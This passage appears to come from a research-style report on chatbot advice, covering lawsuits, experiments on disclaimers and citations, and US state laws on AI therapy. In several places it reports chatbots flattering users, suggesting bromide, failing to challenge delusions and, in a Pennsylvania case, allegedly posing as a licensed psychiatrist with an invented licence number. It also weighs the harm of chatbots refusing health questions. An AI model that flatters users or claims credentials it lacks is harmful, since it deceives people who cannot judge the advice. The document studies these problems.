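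By 1 December 2026, a San Francisco court was handling 33 lawsuits against OpenAI together, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported the same day that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

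State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users and built dependency. Unlike the families' lawsuits, the states' cases don't rest entirely on one person's death, and a court could find that OpenAI misled the public without deciding what caused any particular suicide.

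### From one case to a rate

A well-documented case can show that a kind of harm is possible. The bromide case nearly does this, and one of the lawsuits might too if a court examined the full conversations. One such case can justify fixing a specific fault, such as a chatbot suggesting bromide without asking what it is for.

Cases can't establish how often the harm happens. Dividing 33 lawsuits by a billion users would give a tiny number with no clear meaning, because many injured people never sue and some who do may be wrong about the cause. Good outcomes are even harder to count, because a person whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend on a bad night has no reason to file anything. Lawyers who catch invented citations also go uncounted.

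Case reports also lack a comparison group. If more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning to ChatGPT, some of them will die by suicide however good its replies are. Their families may then find long chatbot conversations from their last days, whether chatbots make suicide more likely, less likely or neither. A transcript can still be damning, for example if the chatbot encouraged someone to die. But to learn whether chatbots raise or lower the number of deaths, researchers would have to follow similar people in crisis, some who use a chatbot and some who don't.

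## Experiments on labels, warnings and aids to checking

The man who poisoned himself with bromide might have stopped if ChatGPT had warned him not to eat it. A chatbot can't always detect which of its answers are dangerous, so developers often attach the same warning to every answer, or every answer on a subject such as health. This kind of label may lead people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

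Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Without a warning, users accept 90% of its answers, right or wrong, which comes to 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. With a warning that makes them equally suspicious of every answer, they accept 60%, or 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The warning leads them to reject six more wrong answers but also 24 more right ones, so it is worth having only if acting on a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the chatbot got only 20 answers right, the same warning would lead users to reject 24 more wrong answers and six more right ones. A warning that lowers all trust equally can therefore be useful for a bad chatbot or a very dangerous subject, but it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

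To find out whether a label does better than this, researchers need to show people both right and wrong answers and record which ones they follow. Many experiments on labels measure only what people say they trust or intend to do.

### A disclaimer on logic questions

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) is one of the exceptions. In its experiment, 397 Americans answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question on their own, read advice from GPT-4o that was randomly chosen to be good or bad, and then answered again. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

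One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had been less sure of, and for a fourth they left out the final answer so that people had to work it out from the reasoning. These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer:

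| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Only the disclaimer clearly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. The other two versions made people follow wrong advice less often. People also followed right advice less often with these versions, but those drops could be due to chance.

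The disclaimer's benefit only just reached statistical significance, and people's final answers did not become detectably more accurate. No version improved the balance for the jars. Leaving out the final answer was the most harmful change there, cutting the share of people who moved at all towards good advice from 91% to 67%. Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times in about ten minutes. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes, and a regular chatbot user could see it thousands of times.

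The disclaimer's success is a little surprising, because it didn't indicate which advice was wrong and the researchers had chosen questions that people couldn't easily look up. But participants could reread the question and test the argument against it, and the disclaimer may have prompted some of them to do so. If so, a disclaimer helps by reminding people of a check they already have, and someone deciding whether to leave their partner may not have one.

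### Disclaimers on health advice

Health warnings reduced trust in chatbots on every part of the questionnaire used in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026). This would be consistent with the warnings making people equally suspicious of everything. Participants' confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot for health information stayed fairly high whether or not they had seen a warning. That isn't very reassuring, because in the experiment with logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one.

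In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) varied the advice as well as the warnings. They showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn or a child's fever. Ten of the chatbot's replies were accurate, and seven included a disclaimer. Some sounded confident and others tentative. Participants rated each reply and said whether they would follow it or seek a second opinion, so the survey measured intentions rather than behaviour.

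Accuracy mattered most. Inaccurate replies scored about two points lower for trust than accurate ones on a seven-point scale, but 11% to 36% of participants still thought each inaccurate reply was accurate. The most convincing one attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration.

Tone made almost no difference to how confident the replies sounded to readers. Among the accurate replies, those written to sound confident scored an average of 5.4, and those written to sound tentative scored 5.3. Subtle hedging may therefore be useless as a warning because readers don't notice it.

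Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether participants wanted a second opinion. The share who did ranged from 50% to 89% across replies with a disclaimer, and from 41% to about 88% across replies without one. The 89% was for a reply that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous, then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. But almost as many participants wanted a second opinion when an inaccurate reply about a rash had no disclaimer, so the bad advice itself may have made them suspicious.

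The survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer because everyone saw the same replies in the same order, the disclaimers had different wording, and they did not appear equally often with accurate and inaccurate advice. The researchers also classified the advice themselves, without a clinician.

Denecke and Gabarron cite research showing that developers have removed medical disclaimers altogether from many commercial chatbots. But they also cite studies in which 70% to 100% of chatbots' health answers included a disclaimer. The studies may have covered different products, questions or dates.

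How much the decline matters depends on how the disclaimers affected trust. If they lowered trust in all answers equally, they become less useful as chatbots become more accurate, because for every bad answer they stop people from trusting, they also put people off more good ones. Specific warnings are more valuable. One reply in the survey told a user with chest pain that it could be a heart attack and that they should call emergency services. A developer can keep that warning and remove the statement that the chatbot is not a doctor.

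### Professional boundaries and reminders that a chatbot isn't human

In mental health, a warning can tell people when to go elsewhere. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and study pressure. Some descriptions promised to protect students' data. Some warned that the chatbot was no substitute for diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, and that students should contact professionals if their distress was severe or urgent. Others included both messages or neither. Each group had 192 students, who then rated statements on a five-point scale:

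| Messages in the description | "Calibrated trust" | Willingness to use the chatbot as a supplement | Risk of overreliance | Intention to seek professional help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.34 | 3.28 | 3.10 | 3.34 |
| Privacy promise | 3.55 | 3.66 | 3.03 | 3.39 |
| Boundary warning | 3.49 | 3.48 | 2.66 | 3.77 |
| Both | 3.98 | 4.00 | 2.42 | 3.96 |

On its own, the boundary warning lowered the risk of overreliance and raised the intention to seek help, each by about 0.4 points. It did not discourage students from using the chatbot, as people often worry warnings will.

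However, nobody used a chatbot, received advice or sought help. A student who has just read that a chatbot can't replace a counsellor will naturally say they wouldn't use it as one. The students' "calibrated trust" also differs from calibrated trust as defined earlier, because there were no right or wrong answers for their trust to match. Zhang and colleagues measured it with statements about the chatbot's usefulness and limits. The privacy promise alone raised the score by 0.21 points and the boundary warning by 0.15, although a promise about data doesn't show whether the advice is good. The scale seems to have partly measured how appealing students found the chatbot.

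Some laws require another kind of label, which reminds users that a chatbot isn't human. It is meant for people who have forgotten this or begun to doubt it. The argument against it is that most users already know, and that some confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who could judge them or gossip. Someone in distress who feels that nobody else will listen may take the reminder as confirmation that they are alone, and may end the conversation before the chatbot has persuaded them to call anyone.

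This argument is plausible but speculative, and it doesn't apply to everyone. A user who believes that a chatbot is conscious and loves them may badly need the reminder. The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that people trusted a reply less when they knew it came from an AI, but its approval affected their judgment just as much. A reminder might likewise make a conversation less comforting without making the chatbot less influential. The boundary warning at least gives a distressed person somewhere else to turn.

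### Warnings that vary with the answer

A chatbot could also express doubt only about the answers most likely to be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with or without a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like the one in the title, people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. According to Jaidka and Cai, first-person doubt reduces overreliance more than impersonal disclaimers do. But expressing doubt can also discourage people from relying on right answers.

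*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a game in which participants decided whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. When the AI's expressions of confidence matched its accuracy, people learned within about 20 rounds to rely on 99% of its confident answers and about 1% of its hesitant ones. When the AI was overconfident, only 66% of its confident answers were right, but people relied on 81% of them in the first 20 rounds. They also began to rely on some of its hesitant answers, and never fully corrected their mistake.

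People in the same study relied on plain statements such as "The answer is (A)" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty. Leaving uncertainty out of a chatbot's answer therefore has much the same effect as expressing certainty.

Visual cues have had mixed results. In the experiment with logic questions, highlighting uncertain words made people follow less advice. But in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), word-level cues made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at finding errors. Cues about how parts of an answer related to each other led people to click on fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the cues as a substitute for checking.

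*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which perfectly accurate confidence scores improved the match between people's trust and the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. If every answer has the same score, the score gives no clue about which ones are wrong. Scores are more useful when they vary, because someone who sees 95% beside one answer and 55% beside another knows which to check first, though they still need a way to check it.

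### Expressing doubt when there is no correct answer

A developer can check whether a chatbot's "80% sure" is accurate by collecting thousands of answers it gave with that score and counting how many were right. If only 60% were, the developer can lower the score or retrain the model. This is possible for questions about drug doses or capital cities, but not for questions such as whether to leave a partner, because nobody can count how many of those answers were right.

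A developer could measure consistency instead. Suppose a chatbot is asked ten times whether a user should leave their job, and recommends resigning nine times. A "90% confident" label would accurately describe how often the chatbot gives that advice, but not how often the advice is good. If the user didn't mention that their manager had just offered them a promotion, all ten answers would have the same flaw. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* suggests that people's own confidence about subjective matters may also depend more on how consistent their choices are than on whether those choices are correct.

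Asking people which expressions of doubt they find appropriate would have the same weakness as using their ratings of advice for training. Agreement among counsellors would be more informative, as long as the chatbot described it as agreement, not as the probability of being right.

According to the review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a mismatch between a system's stated confidence and its accuracy tends to cause overreliance or a loss of trust. With personal advice, the developer and the user may never discover the mismatch. A chatbot can avoid some of this problem by saying what its advice depends on instead of how sure it is. It could say that it has heard only one side of an argument, or that resigning makes sense only if the user could manage for six months without a salary. The user can check both statements. But if the chatbot adds the same caveats to every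 answer, they are no more useful than a general disclaimer.

### Citations and personas

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones.

Citations help people check an answer only if the sources are relevant and people open them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, cites research in which about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations failed to support its answers.

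A pilot study tested whether people are more likely to open a chatbot's sources when it expresses doubt. Participants answered quiz questions with a chatbot whose citations either supported the answer or led to an unrelated page. They opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

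That looks like an easy and effective measure, but the study had only six participants. Some of the figures are also hard to explain. When people had not opened the source, they apparently accepted nearly all the answers if it was unrelated, but only about 62% if it supported the answer. Without having seen the source, they should have accepted both kinds at about the same rate. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but Sohn and colleagues did not report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. An answer can be right even if its citation is unrelated, so someone who rejects every answer with an unrelated citation will reject some right ones.

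Changing a chatbot's persona (the character it plays) has been less effective at getting people to use sources well. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) gave 57 people a prepared conversation about health with either a friendly or a scientific persona. One of the chatbot's three replies contained a false statement, but the linked pages were accurate. Two thirds of participants opened no links. Those with the friendly persona used the source pages more often, but they were no more accurate, and they didn't rely on or trust the chatbot any more or less. Four participants used source pages more than 20 times each, so they may account for much of the difference in use. One participant who hadn't checked the links was satisfied partly because the chatbot had included them.

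A friendly persona can also do harm. The warm chatbot tested by Yazan and colleagues made people more likely to accept wrong answers, and *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports a more extreme result among community health workers in India. In ambiguous cases, workers followed 97% of the right answers and all the wrong ones from a chatbot presented as a friend. With a chatbot presented as an authority, they followed 89% of the right answers and only 7% of the wrong ones.

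This is the largest gap in any of these experiments, and it is probably an overestimate. The estimate was imprecise, and the researchers say the correct answer in the ambiguous cases was unclear or contested, so it is hard to say which advice was wrong. An authoritative manner doesn't reveal errors, so the workers must have found them using their own training, which most people who ask a chatbot about their health don't have.

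### Matching the measure to the user

Jaidka and Cai argue that no single measure will suit everyone, because people differ in both their ability to check answers and their motivation to do so. Combining the two gives four kinds of user:

| | Motivated to check | Not motivated to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to check** | Closest to calibrated trust. Needs quick tools, such as good citations. | Accepts answers out of habit. Needs an interruption, such as a short delay before an important answer. |
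| **Unable to check** | Checks badly, then trusts too much or gives up. Needs guidance, such as help comparing two sources. | Judges answers by their fluency. Needs a prompt to stop and think, or a note that other users checked this answer. |

The same person can move between these groups. A doctor may be able to check a chatbot's medical advice but not its legal advice, and may not check even the medical advice at the end of a long shift.

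Citations and expressions of doubt work only if the user pays attention to them, so Jaidka and Cai expect them to help mainly users who are already motivated. Liao and Sundar's optional button for checking evidence fits this pattern, since trust fell only among those who clicked it. For less motivated users, Jaidka and Cai suggest building the check into the conversation, for example by asking people to rate their confidence before they copy an answer. They would do this only when the stakes are high and the user has been accepting answers without checking, and would always let the user skip it. Earlier research on AI advice found that making people answer first, or wait for the advice, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked it less.

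Jaidka and Cai present their framework as eight predictions for others to test. One is that extra obstacles will backfire for people whose trust is already well calibrated. They also acknowledge that companies have little reason to slow down their own products, and that detecting careless users requires monitoring them.

The framework is less helpful for answers that nobody can check. An experienced lawyer can check a tenancy agreement but is no better than anyone else at verifying advice about their own marriage, so every user belongs in the bottom row on that question. A delay gives users time to think but no new evidence. Guidance could still help if it prompted them to describe their spouse's side.

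Teaching people about chatbots may also help. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, while those who trusted it more were less likely to. But the researchers did not teach anyone, so the more knowledgeable participants may have done better for other reasons.

Advice for the public also tends to distinguish between checkable and uncheckable answers. *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* (2026), from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, recommends asking whether accuracy matters and whether the output is easy to check. If the answer to both is yes, using AI is probably fine, and otherwise the guide advises caution. Taken literally, this would mean being cautious even when accuracy doesn't matter, such as when asking a chatbot to suggest names for a pub quiz team.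 The guide's other advice clarifies the intention, approving of low-stakes uses and warning against relying on AI alone when errors are costly and hard to detect.

Its most useful suggestion for advice that users cannot check is to ask the same question from the opposite side. Someone could ask whether a standing desk is worth buying and then, ideally in a new conversation, whether standing desks are overhyped. If the chatbot agrees both times, it is probably following the user's wording. This lets people test for sycophancy without knowing the right answer, though a chatbot that gives the same advice both times may still be wrong.

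Gradient Institute recommends consulting a qualified person about medical, legal and financial decisions. This is good advice for people who can reach one, but some people ask a chatbot because they can't.

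## Arguments and rules for restricting advisory and emotional use

A restriction goes further than a label, which people can ignore, because it bars a chatbot from giving some kinds of help or from giving them without a professional involved. In the United States, lawmakers have mostly restricted chatbots that talk to children and the use of chatbots for mental health help.

### The case for restriction

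The case combines four claims:

1. People often can't tell when advice about their health, money or relationships is bad, so neither their own experience nor competition between developers will correct it.
2. People tend to prefer answers that flatter them, so competition may even make the advice worse.
3. Some of the people asking are children, in crisis or losing touch with reality.
4. A professional who gives bad advice can face a lawsuit or lose their licence, while a chatbot has no licence to lose.

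Supporters conclude that the law should keep chatbots from giving such advice, or allow it only when a licensed professional is in charge.

The experiments described earlier support the first claim well and the second partly. For the third, Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* describes a 2025 study in which AI systems failed 45% of the time to respond appropriately to statements suggesting a delusion, compared with 7% for human therapists. When a user wrote that they knew they were dead, none of the models told them they were alive. Newer models may do better, but people with delusions are in a poor position to notice when a chatbot responds inappropriately.

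Professional bodies press the fourth claim hardest. The sponsors of a bill on AI therapy argued that therapy should come from people who hold a licence and answer to a licensing board, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 903* (2026). In a letter quoted in the analysis, the American Psychological Association warned that chatbots may fall outside licensing laws because they aren't human.

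Even if all four claims are true, the conclusion depends on a fifth, that people who can't ask a chatbot will be better off. Critics of restriction mostly dispute this claim.

### What people would do instead

Restricting this use would leave many people with nobody to ask. Nearly a third of Californians live in an area with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

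Whether a chatbot's refusal to answer helps people depends on what they do instead. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a worrying symptom, and 850 of them then make a good decision. If the chatbot refused to answer, 95% of those who saw a doctor would decide well, as would 70% of those who decided alone. If 700 people saw a doctor, 665 + 210 = 875 would decide well, so the refusal would help. If only 400 did, the total would be 380 + 420 = 800, so the refusal would do harm. Answering and refusing would lead to equally many good decisions if 600 people saw a doctor.

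The figure of 850 is the most doubtful of these numbers. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, chatbot users were no better at choosing a course of action than people who mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew. If that were still true, about 700 of the 1,000 would decide well with the chatbot, and refusing would do no harm even if nobody saw a doctor. The models in that trial date from 2024, so the case for refusing medical questions depends partly on whether newer chatbots help real patients more than those did.

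Refusals can also lead people to use a less careful chatbot or to ask no one. In a survey by Uswitch, the price-comparison company, 21% of UK adults said they would feel embarrassed or judged asking a professional, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). Supporters of restriction can cite the same survey, in which 18% had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion.

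### Low harm rates, human advisers and free choice

Luettgau and colleagues judged only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages to be potentially harmful. This is good evidence against the claim that chatbots routinely give dangerous advice, but weaker evidence against the worry that they flatter users, because a reviewer who has heard only one side of a story can easily miss flattery.

Professional advice is hard to check too. A couple can't tell whether a counsellor was right to encourage them to stay together, and medical treatment is a standard example of a credence good. Although a licence shows that someone passed an examination and gives clients somewhere to complain, it doesn't guarantee any particular piece of advice. But governments responded to the difficulty of judging doctors by giving doctors duties, so the comparison is a better argument for giving developers similar duties than for giving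 them none.

Any line between information and advice is also difficult to enforce, because conversations move gradually from one to the other. Someone may ask about a tablet's side effects, mention that they have been feeling low, and end by asking whether their husband is the reason. A rule that covered only the last question would apply after the chatbot had already influenced the user. Extending it to the first question would block information that is printed on the packet.

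Finally, adults are free to choose bad advisers, and can already take advice about their marriage from a friend or an astrologer. Even the strictest state laws allow some of this freedom. Illinois's, for example, exempts religious counselling and support from people who have had similar problems. Supporters of restriction can fairly answer that a choice means little when people have no idea how good the advice is, but this supports telling people more about chatbots at least as much as it supports a ban. The argument from free choice is much weaker for children and for people during a psychotic episode.

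### Bans on AI therapy

Other states have copied Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. They must also review any treatment plan it writes.

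The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. On a broad reading, "improve" could cover any chatbot that comforts a lonely person. But the Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and a general chatbot may well qualify. If so, it is odd that clients can get reassurance from ChatGPT without any professional seeing it, when their therapist may not give them a chatbot that offers reassurance between sessions, even if the therapist reads every word.

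The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, with a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation. It also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot could argue that it had not specifically programmed the chatbot for therapy.

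Both laws therefore restrict mental health chatbots most, although these have better evidence of benefit than general chatbots do. The California bill's sponsors cited Therabot, which reduced symptoms of depression in a 2025 trial, as an example of the products that worried them. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada may be denying its residents a safe and effective treatment. But one successful trial doesn't show that similar products are safe, and the study of delusions found the same kind of failure in models built for mental health. A product presented as a therapist also attracts people who are ill, which is a reason to require more evidence from its makers.

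Five more states passed laws in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). With details from Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), a law firm's review, that makes at least eight states with laws aimed at AI in mental health:

| State | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Allows mental health chatbots but requires disclosure and limits advertising and the sale of data |
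| Nevada | July 2025 | No AI programmed to give mental health care or presented as able to give it |
| Illinois | August 2025 | No AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Vermont | June 2026 | No AI mental health services without a professional, except in approved research |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | No therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | No presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional |
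| Maine | July 2026 | No AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | August 2026 | No AI therapy chatbots (a separate law bans insurance payments for psychotherapy by AI from January 2027) |

Vermont's exception for research is valuable because a state that bans all AI therapy cannot study its own residents to find out whether the ban is still justified.

California nearly joined them. Its legislature passed Padilla's bill by 40 votes to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). The state's hospital and medical associations had opposed an earlier version, saying that licensing law already forbids psychotherapy by AI and that the bill would restrict tools that help direct patients to the right care.

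No federal statute covers AI therapy, according to *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey by the maker of a well-being app.

### Bans on posing as a professional

Some states have a narrower rule that forbids chatbots from claiming qualifications they don't have. Nevada bans explicit and implied claims that an AI system is a therapist or doctor. In Tennessee, presenting AI as a mental health professional carries a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and Moen notes that individuals can also sue. A 2025 California law extends the protection of professional titles to AI, so a chatbot may not suggest that its advice comes from a licensed person.

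Older laws may already cover some of these cases. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under its Medical Practice Act. According to Manatt Health, the state alleges that one of the company's chatbots claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invented Pennsylvania licence number. The state wants the court to stop this before anyone proves that a patient was harmed. No court has ruled that the company broke the law, but if Pennsylvania wins, other states may not need a new statute to stop chatbots from posing as doctors.

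Giving users a false licence number is hard to defend. Someone who can't judge the advice may reasonably look for a licence, so faking one removes one of the few useful clues they have. But a rule against false licence numbers doesn't address bad advice from chatbots that make no false claims about themselves, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery sways people just as much when they know it comes from an AI.

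### Compulsory labels and crisis referrals

Utah regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) covers any chatbot that holds conversations like those with a therapist, if its supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can help with mental health conditions. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before first use, after seven days without use and whenever the user asks. The supplier may not sell what users type or use it to choose advertisements for other products. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

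The advertising rule addresses a conflict of interest that a label can't remove. A supplier that earned commission on sleeping tablets would profit when its chatbot recommended them, like a mechanic who both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair. If the supplier can't use a user's distress to choose advertisements, it has less to gain from prolonging that distress.

The Utah law also gives a supplier a defence against some claims under professional licensing law if it files a written safety policy with the state and follows it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development, how the supplier responds to an acute risk of physical harm, and how it tests the chatbot to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. This is a demanding standard, given that the chatbot's users may not be able to get a therapist.

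Another Utah law comes closer than any of these to covering advice in general. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, it requires disclosure in "high-risk" interactions, in which an AI collects sensitive personal information and helps with significant decisions, such as those about finances, law, medicine or mental health. But the law requires only a notice that the user is dealing with AI, which most people who open a chatbot already know.

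Twelve laws in 11 states regulate companion chatbots, which are designed to meet social needs over many conversations. By Moen's count, all require the chatbot to identify itself as AI and refer people with suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California's law took effect in January 2026 and requires chatbots to remind minors periodically to take a break, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Some states require chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI, and others require hourly reminders for minors, according to a map in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

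Crisis referrals work only if the chatbot detects that someone is in danger. In the test of ChatGPT Health, the crisis notice appeared erratically, which suggests that regulators should test whether referral systems work, in addition to checking that companies have them.

Advanced Television reports that new EU rules also require chatbots to tell users that they are machines, and that the UK government is bringing chatbots within its Online Safety Act. The EU disclosure will not show users whether a chatbot's advice is good.

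### Age limits

Lawmakers have gone furthest in restricting chatbots for children. Age limits can either keep children away from a chatbot or change how it behaves with them. California Governor Gavin Newsom rejected the first approach in October 2025, when he vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. Newsday reported that he said the bill might amount to a total ban. He also said that young people can't prepare for a world full of AI if the law keeps them from using it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*.

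In September 2026 he signed a law of the second kind, which requires developers to assess the risks their companion chatbots pose to children and to submit to independent safety audits. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf.

New York's law, signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans 12 kinds of unsafe features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18. These include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The attorney general can sue, and a court could order the company to pay damages, shut down the chatbot or destroy data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

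To treat children differently, a company has to check the age of every user, including adults. New York requires companies to offer at least one way of doing this without government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards. These rules should reassure some adults, but people who value a chatbot's privacy may still dislike proving anything about themselves before they confide in it.

Age is also only a rough guide to vulnerability; the man with bromide poisoning was 60. A rule requiring chatbots to behave differently with anyone who seems suicidal or deluded would protect adults too, but the chatbot would have to detect the person's condition from the conversation.

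### Medical approval and liability

An approval requirement, unlike a ban, lets a company sell a product for a stated medical use once it has shown a regulator that the product is safe and effective enough for that use. In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its AI product, which talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their medicine within limits their clinician sets. Manatt Health calls it the first cleared medical software in which patients deal directly with a large language model.

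The narrow purpose makes this possible. A regulator can test whether a system changes doses correctly, but not whether a general chatbot is safe for everything people might ask. Approval is also slow and expensive, which can favour products that never seek it. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that used prepared replies, closed its app for about 1.5 million people in 2025. The California committee attributes the closure partly to the FDA's requirements and partly to competition from general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of those users may have moved from a product with modest evidence behind it to one that nobody had tested as therapy.

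Liability lets companies release a chatbot but makes them pay for harm. Liability was the most effective remedy in the experiments on credence goods. State legislators introduced about 20 bills on liability for AI in 2026, but none had passed by July, according to Manatt Health. One would have made chatbot providers pay for injuries even if they had acted reasonably. Another would stop developers from avoiding blame by arguing that a clinician should have overruled the AI.

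California lets people sue over violations of its companion chatbot law for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. They must show that they were harmed because the company broke a rule, such as the one on suicide protocols. A court can decide this more easily than whether a chatbot gave bad advice about a divorce.

Companies may refuse to discuss anything sensitive to avoid lawsuits, because they pay damages when a chatbot's answer injures someone but not when its refusal to answer does. Holding developers liable only for careless advice would distort their choices less than holding them liable for every injury, because they could protect themselves by being careful.

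### Staged review in Utah

Utah is also trying a gradual approach with prescriptions. In January 2026 it made an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, and in March another with an AI psychiatry company. Under such agreements, the state relaxes some of its rules so a company can test a product on real patients.

Doctronic's pilot began with a licensed physician reviewing every prescription renewal before it went to a pharmacy. In April the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension, saying that nobody had consulted it and that renewing prescriptions is a task for licensed practitioners. The state refused the next day because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but it promised to consult the board about future health care agreements.

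The review protects patients and supplies the feedback that chatbot users usually lack, since someone qualified checks every answer. The strength of the evidence it provides depends on how many answers the physicians check. If they review 300 renewals and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1%. (At that rate, a set of 300 renewals would contain no serious errors about 5% of the time.) Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 renewals without a serious error, and even then a million renewals could include 1,000 serious errors.

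The reviewing physicians could also become complacent. A physician who has approved 500 sound renewals may read the next one less carefully, as some programmers do when reviewing AI-written code. The state could test for this by occasionally giving physicians a renewal with a known mistake.

Staged review suits prescriptions because physicians can usually agree on whether a renewal is safe. It could also work for tax returns or tenancy agreements. It would be much less informative for advice about leaving a partner, because a reviewer could catch dangerous advice but could not judge whether the rest was right or wrong.

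### What companies do

Companies also set their own restrictions, which can be broader than the law. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy prohibited using its products to give tailored legal or medical advice that requires a licence, unless a professional was appropriately involved. In practice, such a policy limits what businesses may build with a model more than what a person can ask it, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health a few months later.

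Anthropic says Claude is not designed to provide medical guidance or professional care. People have asked it high-stakes questions about medicine doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt, and in such conversations Claude acknowledges its limits and recommends human help. Anthropic recognises that this isn't enough for people who have no one else to ask, and plans to test Claude's safety in these areas with them in mind.

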